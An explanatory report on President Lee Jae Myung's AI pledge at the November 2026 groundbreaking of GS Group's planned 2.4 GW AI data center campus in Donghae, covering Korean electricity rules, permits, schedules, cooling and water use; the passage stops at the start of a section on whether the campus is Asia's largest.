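# President Lee Jae Myung's AI pledge and GS Group's data center campus in Donghae, South Korea

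## What is an AI data center, and who are the parties in Donghae?

The Donghae AI data center campus is a computing complex that GS Group, a South Korean conglomerate, is building in the port city of Donghae, on the country's east coast. Its planned capacity is 2.4 gigawatts. President Lee Jae Myung attended the groundbreaking on November 28, 2026, and pledged to mobilize all government resources to make the country a leader in artificial intelligence, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026).

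An AI data center is a building full of specialized chips that train and run AI models, along with the power and cooling equipment the chips need. Training means using large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running a model, or inference, means computing an answer to each user request. Both consist mostly of a huge number of simple multiplications, many of which a chip can do at once. Chipmakers first developed the graphics processing unit (GPU) to draw images for video games, but it suits this arithmetic far better than the central processing unit (CPU), the main processor in an ordinary computer.

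Older data centers hold mainly CPU servers, storage and networking equipment. The biggest difference in AI data centers is density, according to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 서버만 바꾸면 AIDC?* on the technology site ZDNet Korea. Operators of AI data centers pack several GPUs into one server, so a single rack (the cabinet that holds the servers) draws much more electricity and gives off much more heat. Removing that heat with cold air alone is difficult, so operators are turning to liquid cooling, which brings coolant into the servers or close to them.

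This is also why the industry measures data centers in megawatts rather than square meters. Some South Korean operators who converted older buildings to AI work reportedly filled about a quarter of the floor space and then had no electricity left for more servers. Counting chips would also be a poor measure, since each generation of chips does more than the last.

The government ran into the same problem when defining an AI data center in law. Officials worried that a threshold based on computing performance would soon let a building qualify with a handful of the newest chips, so they leaned toward power as the main measure. The definition matters because a special act on AI data centers, due to take effect in March 2027, makes permits easier to get for these buildings. *비수도권 AIDC 50㎿ 이하 전평 면제…인정 기준도 구체화* (강, 2026) describes the draft decree that the science ministry published on November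 20. Under the draft, a facility must have a minimum quantity of AI chips and the power and cooling equipment to run them. Its total power divided by the power of its computing equipment must also be 1.5 or less.

### Power and energy

A watt measures a rate, the speed at which a device uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Energy is what accumulates when a device draws power over time, much as distance accumulates when a car keeps up a speed. For whole countries the usual unit of energy is the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is 1,000 gigawatts for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws 1 GW without pause uses

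1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh = 8.76 TWh a year.

If the whole Donghae campus drew its planned 2.4 GW constantly, it would use about 21 TWh a year by the same calculation. Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), the state-controlled utility that sells most of the country's electricity, sold 549.4 TWh in 2025, according to Quartr's *Korea Electric Power (015760) Q4 2026 earnings summary*. The campus would use nearly 4% of that amount, and about four times the 5 TWh that all of South Korea's data centers used in 2023. The 2023 figure is from the Korea Energy Economics Institute, as reported in *AI 데이터센터, 전력 더 끌어오기보다 '덜 쓰기'로⋯구글·엔비디아 20여개사 연합* (최, 2026). The institute expects that total to reach 65 TWh by 2060, or as much as 135 TWh if AI spreads faster.

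The 21 TWh figure is a maximum, since no data center runs at full capacity all year. Data centers typically average 50 to 60% of capacity for ordinary cloud computing and above 80% for AI training, according to *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, a guide by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. At 80%, the campus would use about 17 TWh.

The energy a customer uses largely determines how much fuel power plants burn and how large the customer's bill is, while power, the rate of that use, determines whether lines and transformers can cope at the busiest moment. A data center can ease the strain by drawing less power at such moments, without using much less energy over the year. In December 2025 the software company Emerald AI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Britain's National Grid tested this on a cluster of 96 GPUs. 최 reports that the cluster cut its draw by 30% within 40 seconds of an emergency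 signal and kept its high-priority work going. The cluster was tiny compared with a gigawatt campus, and Google, which already limits some of its computing when power is short, concedes that not every data center or AI task can adjust its power use this way.

### What a stated capacity can mean

When a company announces a data center's size in megawatts, the number may refer to the power the whole site can draw from the grid, the IT load (the power drawn by the computers alone), or the rated capacity of the backup equipment for when the grid fails.

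SemiAnalysis classifies data centers by the maximum power of their IT equipment, because operators who rent out space charge by the kilowatt of IT power. Data centers also draw power from the grid for cooling and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for this by dividing total power by IT power. An industry group, The Green Grid, devised the measure in 2006, and it later became an international standard, according to *Data Center Power*, an overview from IEEE, the engineers' professional association. The limit of 1.5 in the South Korean draft decree is the same kind of ratio.

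Suppose a developer announces 1.2 GW and the site only just meets that limit. If the figure means total site power, the computers get 800 MW. If it means IT load, the computers get the full 1.2 GW and the site needs 1.8 GW from the grid. Of two campuses with the same announced figure, one could therefore have 50% more computing capacity and draw 50% more power from the grid.

People can also overstate a data center's size by using the combined rating of its backup generators. Data centers normally keep diesel generators large enough to carry their full load, with batteries to cover the 10 to 30 seconds the engines need to start. A planning document from the California Energy Commission describes a data center with a load of 80 MW and 33 backup generators. Those generators run only when the utility's supply fails, and they have no connection for sending power to the grid. Operators also install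 spare units in case one breaks down, so the combined rating can exceed the most the site ever draws.

South Korean rules often use contracted power, the maximum that a customer agrees with the utility to draw. It covers the whole site. Even a correctly labeled figure may cover more than one site. For example, 최 notes that the operator KT Cloud plans over 1 GW of AI data centers by 2031, spread across some 20 locations.

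### How South Korea sells electricity

Most electricity in South Korea passes through KEPCO. The government owns 51% of the company, which holds the entire transmission and distribution business, according to Quartr's *Korea Electric Power (015760) H1 2025 earnings summary* (2026). KEPCO also owns one nuclear and five non-nuclear generating companies and buys electricity from independent producers, according to edgar.tools' *KOREA ELECTRIC POWER CORP*, a summary of its US securities filing. KEPCO's *한국전력공사 2025년 반기 결산실적 발표* (2025) quotes a credit assessment that put the company's share of national generation at about 65 to 70%.

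Generators sell into a wholesale market run by the Korea Power Exchange. KEPCO buys electricity there, carries it over its lines and sells it to homes, shops and factories. The market has a single national price, the system marginal price, which broadly follows the cost of the most expensive plant needed in a given hour. A plant on the east coast and a plant beside Seoul earn the same price, even if the lines between them are full. The wholesale price therefore gives nobody a reason to locate large electricity users near power plants.

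*Regional dynamics drive South Korea's power market shift* (Won, 2026) reports that the capital region (Seoul, Incheon and Gyeonggi Province) accounted for 40% of electricity demand in 2024, and that analysts at S&P Global expect it to generate only about half of the electricity it needs through 2050. The region also has more than 70% of the country's data centers. New transmission lines are slow to build. KEPCO began one line in the west of the country in 2003, planned to finish it in 2012, and completed it in December 2024 after years of local opposition (Won, 2026). An adviser at the law firm Kim & Chang told a parliamentary forum covered by Digital Today that an AI data center takes one to two years to build once work starts, while a grid expansion can take ten. In August 2026 the National Assembly allowed private companies to build transmission lines, which only KEPCO could do before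 (김, 2026, *앞으로 민간기업도 송전망 건설한다…‘3대 메가’ 전력수요 대응*).

A large new user also has to show that the grid can serve it. According to the legal guide *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a project that will use 10 MW or more in a government-designated region must pass a grid impact assessment, which covers local power supply, voltage and community acceptance. Of 522 applications for data centers in the capital region around Seoul between August 2024 and March 2026, 한 counts 10 with final approval, totaling 1,010 MW. Some of the others were still under review, so this is not a true approval rate, but it does show how tight the grid is there.

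A company that wants to avoid KEPCO's tariff can try a power purchase agreement (PPA), a contract by which a user buys electricity directly from a generator. South Korea has allowed these since 2021, within narrow limits. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on a Korea-Specific Nuclear PPA Model*, describe the rules:

- The electricity must come from solar, wind, hydro, marine, geothermal or bioenergy.
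- The generator must normally be larger than 1 MW and the buyer's demand above 300 kW.
- The buyer must take everything the generator supplies, hour by hour.

Some contracts run directly between the two sides, and in others KEPCO stands in the middle. Nuclear power is excluded. (The researchers work at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute and would like to see that change.)

Renewables made up only 10.6% of South Korea's electricity generation in 2024, so the supply of eligible electricity is small. An AI data center also runs day and night, but a solar contract covers only part of the day.

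The special act on AI data centers that the National Assembly passed in May 2026 provides for direct PPAs with renewable generators. An earlier version would also have let data centers outside the capital region buy power from plants that burn liquefied natural gas (LNG). A parliamentary committee removed that part over concerns that tying gas plants to particular customers would make the national grid harder to run, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's briefing, *Special Act on the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Industry* (2026). In July, opposition lawmaker Koh Dong-jin submitted a bill to let nuclear operators sell power directly to chip and AI companies, as 신 (2026) reported in *고동진 의원 "원전 PPA 허용"…반도체·AI 기업 전력공급 지원법 발의*.

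The usual argument against wider PPAs is that if the largest users leave KEPCO for cheaper direct contracts, the cost of maintaining the grid could fall on everyone else. Bizhankook's *Why Can't Korea Utilize 'PPAs' to Solve AI-Era Power Supply Needs?*, written before the act passed, calls this the "cherry-picking" controversy and says it has kept energy officials cautious. It adds that KEPCO's tariff is often still the cheaper option for data centers. It also describes one exception, special zones where a 2024 law permits direct sales from some gas plants and small nuclear reactors. When the article was written, nobody had signed such a contract because the government had not issued the detailed rules. For now, a data center next to a coal, gas or nuclear plant will almost always still buy its electricity from KEPCO.

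### Lee, GS Group and Donghae

Lee Jae Myung has been president since June 2025, when he won a snap election after the Constitutional Court removed his predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, for briefly imposing martial law. His single five-year term ends in June 2030. Lee belongs to the center-left Democratic Party and was earlier mayor of Seongnam and governor of Gyeonggi Province, both in the capital region. His government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

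GS Group is a chaebol, a family-controlled Korean conglomerate. The Huh family built up its businesses as partners in what became LG, the electronics and chemicals group, and separated from LG in the mid-2000s. GS refines oil, generates power, constructs buildings and plants, and runs a large chain of convenience stores. It brings experience in energy and construction to the project, but does not make AI chips. *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도⋯허태수 "글로벌 허브 도약 출발점* (장, 2026) lists the heads of its construction arm, GS E&C, and its energy company, GS E&R, among the guests at the groundbreaking. In June 2026 the group, chaired by Huh Tae-soo, set up a separate company, GS AI Infra, to develop its AI data centers, with Do Hyun-soo as chief executive.

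Donghae is a port and industrial city in Gangwon Province, about 190 kilometers east of Seoul, with fewer than 100,000 people. Its name means "East Sea", the Korean name for the Sea of Japan. The government created the city in 1980 by joining the harbor town of Mukho with Bukpyeong, to its south. Cement has long been a mainstay of the local economy. According to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026), the campus is going up in an industrial park in Bukpyeong, and GS cited the region's abundant electricity generation.

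## What happened on November 28, and what did Lee promise?

In a speech at the groundbreaking of the Donghae campus on Saturday, November 28, Lee promised that the government would use all its capabilities to make South Korea a leading country in AI, and that people and businesses in Gangwon would share in the gains from the campus. Published accounts of the day include no new money, law, deadline or purchase to back up these promises.

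### The ceremony

The groundbreaking started phase one, the first 1.2 GW of the campus. GS had presented its plan on June 29, when the government announced its three megaprojects to invest in semiconductors, AI data centers and physical AI (robots and other machines run by AI) outside the capital region. The science ministry says Donghae is the first of the megaprojects' gigawatt-scale data centers to start construction (박, 2026, *AI 데이터센터 메가프로젝트 시동… GS, 1.2GW 동해센터 첫삽*).

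*李대통령, 동해 AIDC 착공식서 전폭 지원 약속* (이, 2026), on the news site Pressian, has the longest guest list. Chairman Huh Tae-soo led the GS side. Bae Kyung-hoon, deputy prime minister and minister of science and ICT, and Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, attended for the government. Governor Woo Sang-ho of Gangwon, formerly Lee's senior secretary for political affairs, and Donghae's mayor, Lee Jeong-hak, also came. President Lee brought six people from his own office, including the senior secretary for AI, an adviser on strategic investment and a secretary for small businesses.

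Three members of the National Assembly attended, all from Gangwon constituencies. Song Ki-heon chairs the committee that oversees the science ministry. According to 최 (2026), *李, '亞 최대' GS 동해 AIDC 착공식 참석…“강원, AI 핵심 거점 도약*, Huh Young belongs to President Lee's Democratic Party and Lee Cheol-gyu to the conservative People Power Party, the main opposition. Lee Cheol-gyu's constituency includes Donghae, which would be reason enough for him to attend.

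Donghae's coast is a popular place to watch the sunrise, and Huh Tae-soo said in his welcome speech that he wanted people to visit to see the future of the AI industry too. He called the campus a starting point for South Korea to become a global hub of the AI age. He also said the investment would create local jobs, open opportunities for local companies and give young people in the area hope for the future, as 장 reports.

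After the ceremony Lee looked at equipment that South Korean manufacturers want to sell to data centers. LG Electronics showed liquid cooling, according to a photo caption in 배 (2026), *이 대통령, 온누리상품권으로 노가리·마른오징어 구매…강릉 상인 격려*, and LS Electric showed power equipment. When Lee heard that LG now sourced all of its cooling parts in South Korea and had cut water use to zero, he asked, "You've cut water use to zero?" Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water, so their water use matters to the towns that host them. But LG was describing its own product, and its claim does not show how much water the Donghae campus will use. GS has named LS Electric, the steelmaker POSCO, the telecom company LG Uplus and Honeywell Technologies as its partners, but not LG Electronics. GS has said it will draw on liquid-cooling technology from its own oil refiner, GS Caltex.

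Lee then drove up the coast to Gangneung and visited the dried-seafood market in Jumunjin. He asked the merchants how business was and bought dried squid and young pollack with Onnuri vouchers, which the government issues for use in traditional markets. *李대통령, 주문진시장 방문해 민생 점검… 오징어·노가리 구입* (조, 2026) reports that, according to his deputy spokesperson, Jeon Ye-hyun, he went to see year-end grocery prices and living conditions for himself. He also visited a natural products research institute in Gangneung and then the construction site of an underground dam that will store groundwater against drought, according to *李대통령, 강릉 지하수저류댐 공사 현장 점검…가뭄 대응·취수원 살펴* (박, 2026). Gangneung had a severe drought in 2025.

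Lee had made a similar trip the weekend before. On November 21 he visited the construction site of SK Group's AI data center in Ulsan, an industrial city in the southeast, and two traditional markets there. He told people that next year would be a little better, according to 이 (2026), in *李, 울산 전통시장 깜짝 방문 “내년엔 좀 더 좋아질 것*. Visiting both a data center and markets fits the message of the Donghae speech, in which Lee said that small shops should benefit from very large investments.

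### The argument of the speech

Lee based his argument on the claim that countries were fighting a "war without gunfire" over AI, a phrase the Yonhap news agency translated as "a silent war at the national level."

According to 이, Lee said a country even one step late would chase the others forever, while a country one step ahead would change the game and have unlimited opportunities. For that reason, he said, "the government will mobilize all its capabilities" so that South Korea becomes a leading country that sets global standards and shows others the way.

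Lee said the Donghae data center would catalyze early investment by global companies. He also said that Gangwon's sweat and resources had formed the backbone of South Korea's industrialization, and that the province would now become a key hub of the AI industry. Those resources were largely coal and limestone. Gangwon's mines supplied much of the country's coal during the decades of fast growth, and its cement plants supplied the construction industry. Lee ended with the same image as Huh, comparing the data center to the sun rising over the East Sea.

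The argument depends mostly on the claim about speed. If a country that starts late can catch up, the government can be selective about what it supports and when. Mobilizing everything at once makes sense only if it can't. The quoted passages contain no evidence that a late country stays behind, and South Korea's own history is a fairly good counterexample. Its memory chip makers and shipbuilders both started well behind Japanese rivals and overtook them.

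It is easier to defend the weaker claim that being early could matter a lot for attracting investment, even if it doesn't settle which country leads in AI. Global companies that need computing power in Asia will need less of it in South Korea once they have built or rented capacity in another country. This argument is close to what Lee said about the campus as a catalyst, but it is about winning customers and would not show that South Korea was about to set the world's standards.

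The Donghae timetable is also slow for a race that a single step can decide. The campus will add no computing power until GS finishes the first 100 MW, which it plans to do in the second quarter of 2028, about a year and a half after the speech. GS plans to finish the rest of phase one by 2029. Lee described a contest between states, but the campus belongs to a private company, which could rent its capacity to foreign customers.

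### The promise to the nation

English-language reports give two versions of the pledge. The Korea Times, which carried Yonhap's story, opens by saying Lee would mobilize all government "resources", but quotes him as saying "capabilities". The Korean word, 역량 (*yeongnyang*), means capability or capacity. "Resources" suggests a budget, while "capabilities" could just as well mean faster permits, coordination between ministries or diplomatic help in attracting foreign investors, and Lee did not say which he meant.

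Lee had made much the same pledge on June 29. At the briefing on the megaprojects, he said the government would commit its "full capacity" to enabling corporate investment (Moon, 2026, *Lee vows to complete 'Korean-style AI industrial revolution' led by regions*). That pledge also included a dedicated director inside the presidential office to get the projects done quickly.

A year earlier, on June 20, 2025, Lee had spoken at the launch of the Ulsan data center, his first regional event as president. Asiae's *President Lee* records that he compared the project to the Gyeongbu Expressway, the highway between Seoul and Busan that became a symbol of South Korea's industrialization. He said the country was taking its first bold step toward becoming the AI hub of the Asia-Pacific and one of the world's top three AI powers.

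The goal in the Donghae speech, to become a country that "sets global standards", was more ambitious than the Ulsan goal of a place in the top three. It was also vaguer, because it is much harder to tell when a country has met it than to check a top-three place against an agreed ranking.

### The promise to the region

Lee's regional promises were more concrete, at least about who should benefit. 장 (2026), in *李대통령 "AI 경쟁, 총성 없는 전쟁⋯정부 모든 역량 동원*, reports that he wanted large private investments to lead to regional industrial growth and jobs. He named three groups:

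- Companies in power, energy, cooling and air conditioning, which should become more competitive by helping to build and run the data center.
- Small and medium-sized firms in the region.
- Neighborhood shops.

Lee said the government would help spread the benefits to all of them. He did not say how, and the accounts mention no local hiring quota, minimum share of contracts for Gangwon firms, or fund for small businesses.

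The first group has the most obvious way to gain, since a data center has to buy transformers, switchgear and cooling equipment. But the big suppliers are national companies, and the two whose displays Lee visited, LS Electric and LG Electronics, have their headquarters in the capital region. If they win the orders, South Korean industry will benefit, but Gangwon will benefit only to the extent that they manufacture or subcontract there. Shops would gain mostly from construction workers' spending, which will fall once the buildings are finished unless the campus attracts other employers.

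Lee also praised Gangwon Province and Donghae for completing the main permits in three months. He called this a result of "active administration", a standard civil service term for officials using their discretion to solve problems instead of waiting for instructions. Other local governments can see from the praise what the president wants from them, but it doesn't commit the central government to anything.

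### Was there any new commitment?

No new state funding, government deadline or legislation appears in the coverage of the speech or in related statements from the presidential office, the science ministry and GS. The reported 30 trillion won for the facilities, and up to 120 trillion won with computing equipment, are GS's estimates for the project, not state spending. The 2029 date is GS's construction target. The special act on AI data centers had already passed in May.

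The reports quote only parts of the speech, so a minor announcement could have gone unreported. But so many reporters are unlikely to have missed a new budget, bill or state contract, especially since officials would have wanted the publicity.

Lee offered neither a purchase commitment nor a guaranteed date for the full grid connection. The purchase commitment would probably have meant the most to GS. If the government had agreed to rent part of the campus for several years, GS would have had an income to show its lenders before it bought the chips. A guaranteed connection date would also have reduced the risk.

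The pledge still has some substance, because the government had already started work on some of the obstacles. In July it set up a task force of several ministries to deal with sites, power, water and financing for the AI data center projects (Kim, 2026, *Government Task Force Launched to Support AI Data Center Mega-Projects*). The speech is best read as a public promise to continue that work. Lee's presence may also have had some practical effect, since officials who have watched the president break ground on a project know he will ask about it later.

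### Reactions

The first reports consist almost entirely of what the participants said. 이, 장, The Korea Times and The Korea Herald's *Lee attends groundbreaking ceremony for major AI data center in Gangwon* (2026) quote no critic, independent expert or Donghae resident. Both newspapers ran a Yonhap story and repeat the presidential office's description of the project as the largest AI infrastructure facility in Asia, although Yonhap itself calls it only "one of Asia's largest".

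The reports also differ slightly on who held the ceremony. 장's report names GS, while *전국 첫 기가와트급 '동해 GS AI데이터센터' 착공* (배, 2026), which follows the provincial government's account, names Gangwon Province.

Jang Dong-hyuk, who heads the opposition People Power Party, had spent the week calling for President Lee's removal from office. According to a headline on the page of *李, 강릉 주문진건어물시장 방문…온누리상품권으로 건어물 구매* (2026), from the business news site 이데일리, Jang vowed on the day of the groundbreaking to march on the presidential office and raised the possibility of impeachment. His attacks that week were about President Lee himself and a fight over impeaching the chief justice, Jo Hee-de. Lee Cheol-gyu, a lawmaker from Jang's party, was among the guests in Donghae and helped celebrate the project, which is in his constituency.

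Industry's response came mainly through displays at the site by companies with products to sell. Korea Pro, a subscription service that analyzes South Korean politics and business, presented the groundbreaking as part of an attempt to turn data center investment into export growth. This reading emphasizes Lee's hope that South Korean makers of power and cooling equipment would become more competitive by supplying projects at home, a part of his speech that drew less attention than his remark about a war without gunfire.

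## What is GS building, and by when?

GS plans a 2.4 GW campus in two phases of 1.2 GW each. So far it has started on the first 100 MW, about 4% of the total, and expects to finish it in the second quarter of 2028. The rest of phase one should follow by 2029, while phase two is still only planned.

### The parts of the campus

Phase one is split between two pieces of land. 장 reports that GS will build 700 MW on about 80,000 pyeong (roughly 264,000 square meters, or about 37 soccer fields) in the Bukpyeong No. 2 General Industrial Complex, where the groundbreaking took place, and another 500 MW on "additional land". GS will divide the Bukpyeong site into three zones, according to 송 (2026), in *GS, 1.2GW AI 데이터센터 착공…허태수 “글로벌 AI 허브로*. The first 100 MW block presumably counts toward the 700 MW.

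| Part | Capacity | Land | Permits and construction | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 100 MW | Main site in Bukpyeong | Building permit in October 2026; work has started | Second quarter of 2028 |
| Rest of the main site | About 600 MW | Main site in Bukpyeong | No building permit reported | By 2029 |
| Second part of phase one | 500 MW | "Additional land", location unspecified | No building permit reported | By 2029 |
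| Phase two | 1.2 GW | Unspecified | No building permit reported | 2030, in one newspaper's account |

The first block alone would be a large data center by current South Korean standards. The ten projects around Seoul that won final grid approval between August 2024 and March 2026 average 101 MW each. The other 2.3 GW planned for Donghae would make the campus far larger than these projects.

Most of that capacity does not yet have a known site. GS's plan for Bukpyeong uses about 380 square meters of land per megawatt. At that density, the 500 MW on additional land would need about 190,000 square meters, and phase two about 450,000. GS could use less land by building higher or packing the racks more densely, but it probably still has to find much more than it has shown so far.

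The sources also differ on the size of the main site. When GS signed its agreement with the province and the city in July, the figure was 231,000 square meters, according to w.media's *Gangwon and GS sign agreement for 2.4 GW AI data center campus* (2026). That is almost exactly 70,000 pyeong, so rounding in the conversion does not explain the gap. GS may have added about 10,000 pyeong between July and November, or the two figures may be based on different site boundaries.

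The site's planned capacity changed more than its area. In July, w.media described the 231,000 square meters as the site of the whole 2.4 GW campus. By November, a slightly larger area was to hold only 700 MW. Either GS revised its design or the July announcement conflated the whole project with its first piece of land.

Phase two will probably also be in Donghae, though the sources are somewhat ambiguous. The science ministry described the whole 2.4 GW as a plan for Donghae, as 박 reports, and Gangwon Province treats it the same way. But 송 describes the Donghae data center as phase one of a 2.4 GW project, and The Korea Times has a similar sentence, which could mean that phase two will go somewhere else. GS does want to build AI data centers outside Donghae, on land it already owns and on new sites, as 장 reports.

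It is also unclear what the megawatts measure. According to Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026), a GS AI Infra listing describes 100 MW, 1.2 GW and 2.4 GW as the scale of the plan but does not define them as grid intake, IT load or backup power capacity. If the 100 MW is IT load, the first block could need as much as 150 MW from the grid under the draft decree's limit of 1.5. GS will have to choose one definition when it signs up customers.

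### From the agreement to the groundbreaking

GS founded GS AI Infra on June 11, 2026, under its holding company, GS Corp. It presented the campus at the government's megaprojects briefing 18 days later and signed the agreement with Gangwon and Donghae in early July. Governor Woo Sang-ho had just taken office and, according to 배, ordered a task force for AI data centers as his first official act. He said the province would fast-track permits and handle water and electricity while GS concentrated on investing.

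On September 29 Woo visited the site with the mayor and the heads of three GS companies. The land was still empty, and the parties aimed to finish the permits by October, according to *우상호, 강원 ‘120조 메가프로젝트’ 동해 AI데이터센터 현장 점검..연내 착공 확인* (함, 2026). GS also briefed residents before construction began.

배, following the province's account, lists three main procedures: the grid impact assessment, a change to the industrial complex's management plan, and the building permit. President Lee praised local officials for completing these in three months. How impressive that is depends on how much of the campus the procedures cover.

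The building permit, which the city granted in October, covers only the 100 MW facility, according to Voltgrid News's summary of a report in the newspaper Jaekyung Ilbo. GS will therefore need further building permits for the remaining 1.1 GW of phase one and for all of phase two.

Jaekyung Ilbo reports that the province completed the grid impact assessment within three months of the July agreement, but the coverage does not give the capacity assessed. Voltgrid News cites a Seoul Economic Daily report that construction had begun on a 100 MW portion that has both its building and power permits. This wording suggests that the power approval, too, may cover only 100 MW. If so, GS still faces the harder test of whether the grid can spare 1.2 GW.

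An industrial complex's management plan sets out which industries may move in and how they may use the land. The plan probably had to change because a data center is not a factory. The approval concerns land use more than power capacity, so it may well help later buildings on the main site. It would not help with the additional land if that land lies outside the complex.

Officials moved quickly, but on a single building of fairly ordinary size, and they may not be able to approve the other 2.3 GW at the same speed. The province can speed up its own paperwork, and its governor badly wants the project, but it does not run the national grid.

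### Why the dates differ

Reports disagree on when GS will complete each phase, but reading them in order of publication clears up most of the confusion. On June 30, GS planned to complete 1.2 GW by 2028 and reach 2.4 GW by 2029 (Han, 2026, *Future Survival at Stake… GS Holdings Joins Naver in All-Out Effort*). The July agreement kept those dates. *GS AI Infra*, an entry in Baxtel's data center directory, puts phase one online by December 2028.

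By the groundbreaking, GS had moved the completion of phase one to 2029. Its statement, as 장 and 송 report it, has no date for phase two, but the Seoul Economic Daily reported 2030, according to Voltgrid News. If that is right, both phases were delayed by about a year in the five months before construction started.

GS's schedule has slipped since June, when it planned to finish 1.2 GW in 2028. It now plans to finish the first 100 MW that year, with other blocks to follow in sequence. Some of those could also open before the end of 2028, but GS has not promised any. The two dates given for the first block, "the second quarter" and "the first half" of 2028, differ only in precision.

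None of the reports explains the delay. The original schedule was very ambitious, giving GS about two and a half years to get permits for, build and connect 1.2 GW of data centers on empty land. Engineers may simply have replaced the first estimate with a later date. GS may also have found that phase one needed more land, which would fit with the extra 500 MW site.

The new schedule is still demanding. GS has 16 to 19 months for the first 100 MW. After that block opens, it has about 18 months to add 1,100 MW by the end of 2029, or roughly 60 MW a month. For comparison, Han reports that the internet company Naver plans to go from 55 MW of AI capacity in the first half of 2027 to 200 MW by 2028, at a data center it already operates.

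GS can only do this by putting up many buildings at once. An adviser at Kim & Chang told the National Assembly forum that an AI data center takes an estimated one to two years to build. On that estimate, GS must start the last blocks of phase one by the end of 2028 if they take one year, or by the end of 2027 if they take two, and it needs the permits before then. If GS has no building permits for several hundred more megawatts and no named site for the 500 MW by the end of 2027, the 2029 date will be very hard to believe.

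### Cooling and water

GS has not announced a cooling design, as Voltgrid News notes. It must have drawings for the first block, since it has a permit to build it, but its public statements are fairly general. 장 describes a strategy of using liquid-cooling technology from GS Caltex. The province says GS might study seawater cooling in the future.

These two ideas are compatible because they deal with different stages of the same process. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. In a common form of liquid cooling, coolant flows through a metal plate on top of the chip, picks up the heat and carries it to a heat exchanger, where the heat passes into a second loop of water. (Another method submerges the whole server in a fluid that does not conduct electricity.) The second loop releases the heat outside the building, and how it does so largely determines how much water the site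 uses.

The usual choices are:

- **Evaporation.** Cooling towers let some of the water evaporate, which removes heat cheaply but uses up fresh water.
- **Air.** Fans blow outside air over sealed pipes, sometimes with the help of chillers. This uses almost no water but more electricity.
- **Seawater.** Pumps bring in cold seawater, which takes up heat through a heat exchanger and returns to the sea warmer.

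No figure for the campus's water use has appeared, but basic physics indicates what is at stake. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.45 megajoules of heat. If the first block gave off 100 MW of heat and shed all of it this way, it would evaporate

100 MJ per second ÷ 2.45 MJ per kilogram ≈ 41 kg per second ≈ 3,500 tonnes a day.

At 1.2 GW, the same calculation gives about 42,000 tonnes of water a day. South Koreans each use roughly 300 liters of tap water a day, so Donghae's population of under 100,000 uses less than 30,000 tonnes. Phase one could therefore use more fresh water than the city's residents if it ran at full power and relied wholly on evaporation for cooling. This is a worst case, not a forecast, and GS has not said it will do this. With sealed loops and air cooling, the campus might use very little water.

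During the September visit, Woo reviewed plans for an early start on the site's water and power supplies, according to 함. That suggests the campus will need a lot of water, though even a data center with sealed cooling loops needs some to fill them and for its staff.

Donghae is on the coast, so GS could cool the campus with seawater and avoid most of the demand for fresh water. Modern AI chips can run on fairly warm coolant, so seawater might also save much of the electricity that chillers need. But it would take a very large flow, about 42 cubic meters per second, to remove 1.2 GW of heat if the water warmed by 7°C. GS would also need intake and discharge pipes, salt-resistant equipment, and permission to release warm water into the sea.

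배 reports only that GS valued the "possibility" of reviewing seawater cooling later. A seawater system is unlikely to be ready when the first block opens in the second quarter of 2028. That block will most likely use a more conventional method, and any seawater cooling would serve later blocks. It is too early to count seawater cooling as an environmental benefit of the campus.

### Who is doing the work

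GS AI Infra is the developer, and it relies on other companies in the group, mainly GS E&C, for much of the expertise. GS cites GS E&C's design and building experience as one of its advantages. *GS건설, 데이터센터가 새 성장축···'동해 프로젝트' 수혜 기대* (박, 2026) describes Donghae as part of GS E&C's move into developing and operating data centers, so its role could go beyond construction.

On July 1, Hana Securities raised its target price for GS E&C's shares from 45,000 to 52,000 won, partly because it expected the group's plans to lead to more data center orders, according to *GS Engineering & Construction Corp Expected to Win Donghae Data Center Contract* (Kim, 2026). Coverage of the groundbreaking, however, mentions no signed building contract, price or contractual completion date, although some builder must be at work on the first block.

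GS E&C would probably have to disclose a contract for the whole of phase one, because South Korea requires listed companies like it to disclose contracts that are large relative to their sales. Such a filing would be better evidence of the schedule than anything GS has published so far. Voltgrid News notes that even the investment figures in the press are estimates and do not come from a filing.

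장 reports that GS has signed memoranda with four companies outside the group, LS Electric, POSCO, LG Uplus and Honeywell Technologies, covering the supply of equipment and the design and operation of the data centers. The press also uses the Korean term for these memoranda, 업무협약 (*eommu hyeobyak*), for GS's July agreement with the province and the city. Such documents normally record an intention to work together and leave prices, quantities and delivery dates for later contracts.

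장 does not say which company will do what, though their usual businesses give a fair idea. LS Electric would presumably supply power equipment. LG Uplus already operates data centers, so it could help with design and operation. Honeywell is known for building controls, among other things.

POSCO's part is the best documented. It will help choose the steel from early in the project, according to a summary of another Newsway story that appears alongside 유 (2026), *GS그룹, 동해에 120조원 규모 AI 인프라 착공···1.2GW 데이터센터 첫 삽*. The products POSCO is promoting for data centers include a steel sheet that blocks electromagnetic interference. Early involvement gives POSCO a good chance of selling its steel to GS but does not yet amount to an order.

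Elice Group showed AI servers at the ceremony, but neither it nor LG Electronics is a named partner, so Elice's display is weak evidence of what GS will install.

The memorandum with LS Electric may be the most urgent to turn into a contract. Large transformers have become scarce as data centers and grid operators compete for them. In some countries buyers wait two years or more, and the first block is due in less than two years. If GS has not already ordered its transformers, it will have to do so soon, and it may depend on a domestic supplier delivering faster.

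## Is it Asia's biggest AI data center campus?

The Donghae campus would probably not be Asia's biggest, even if GS builds all 2.4 GW. A campus in Abu Dhabi is planned at 5 GW, and investors announced a 3 GW project in southwestern South Korea more than a year before GS presented its own. Donghae compares more favorably with the Indian projects the South Korean press has compared it with, if both of its phases count as one site.

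### Where the claim comes from

Three days after GS presented its plan in June, Park called the campus the largest in Asia.

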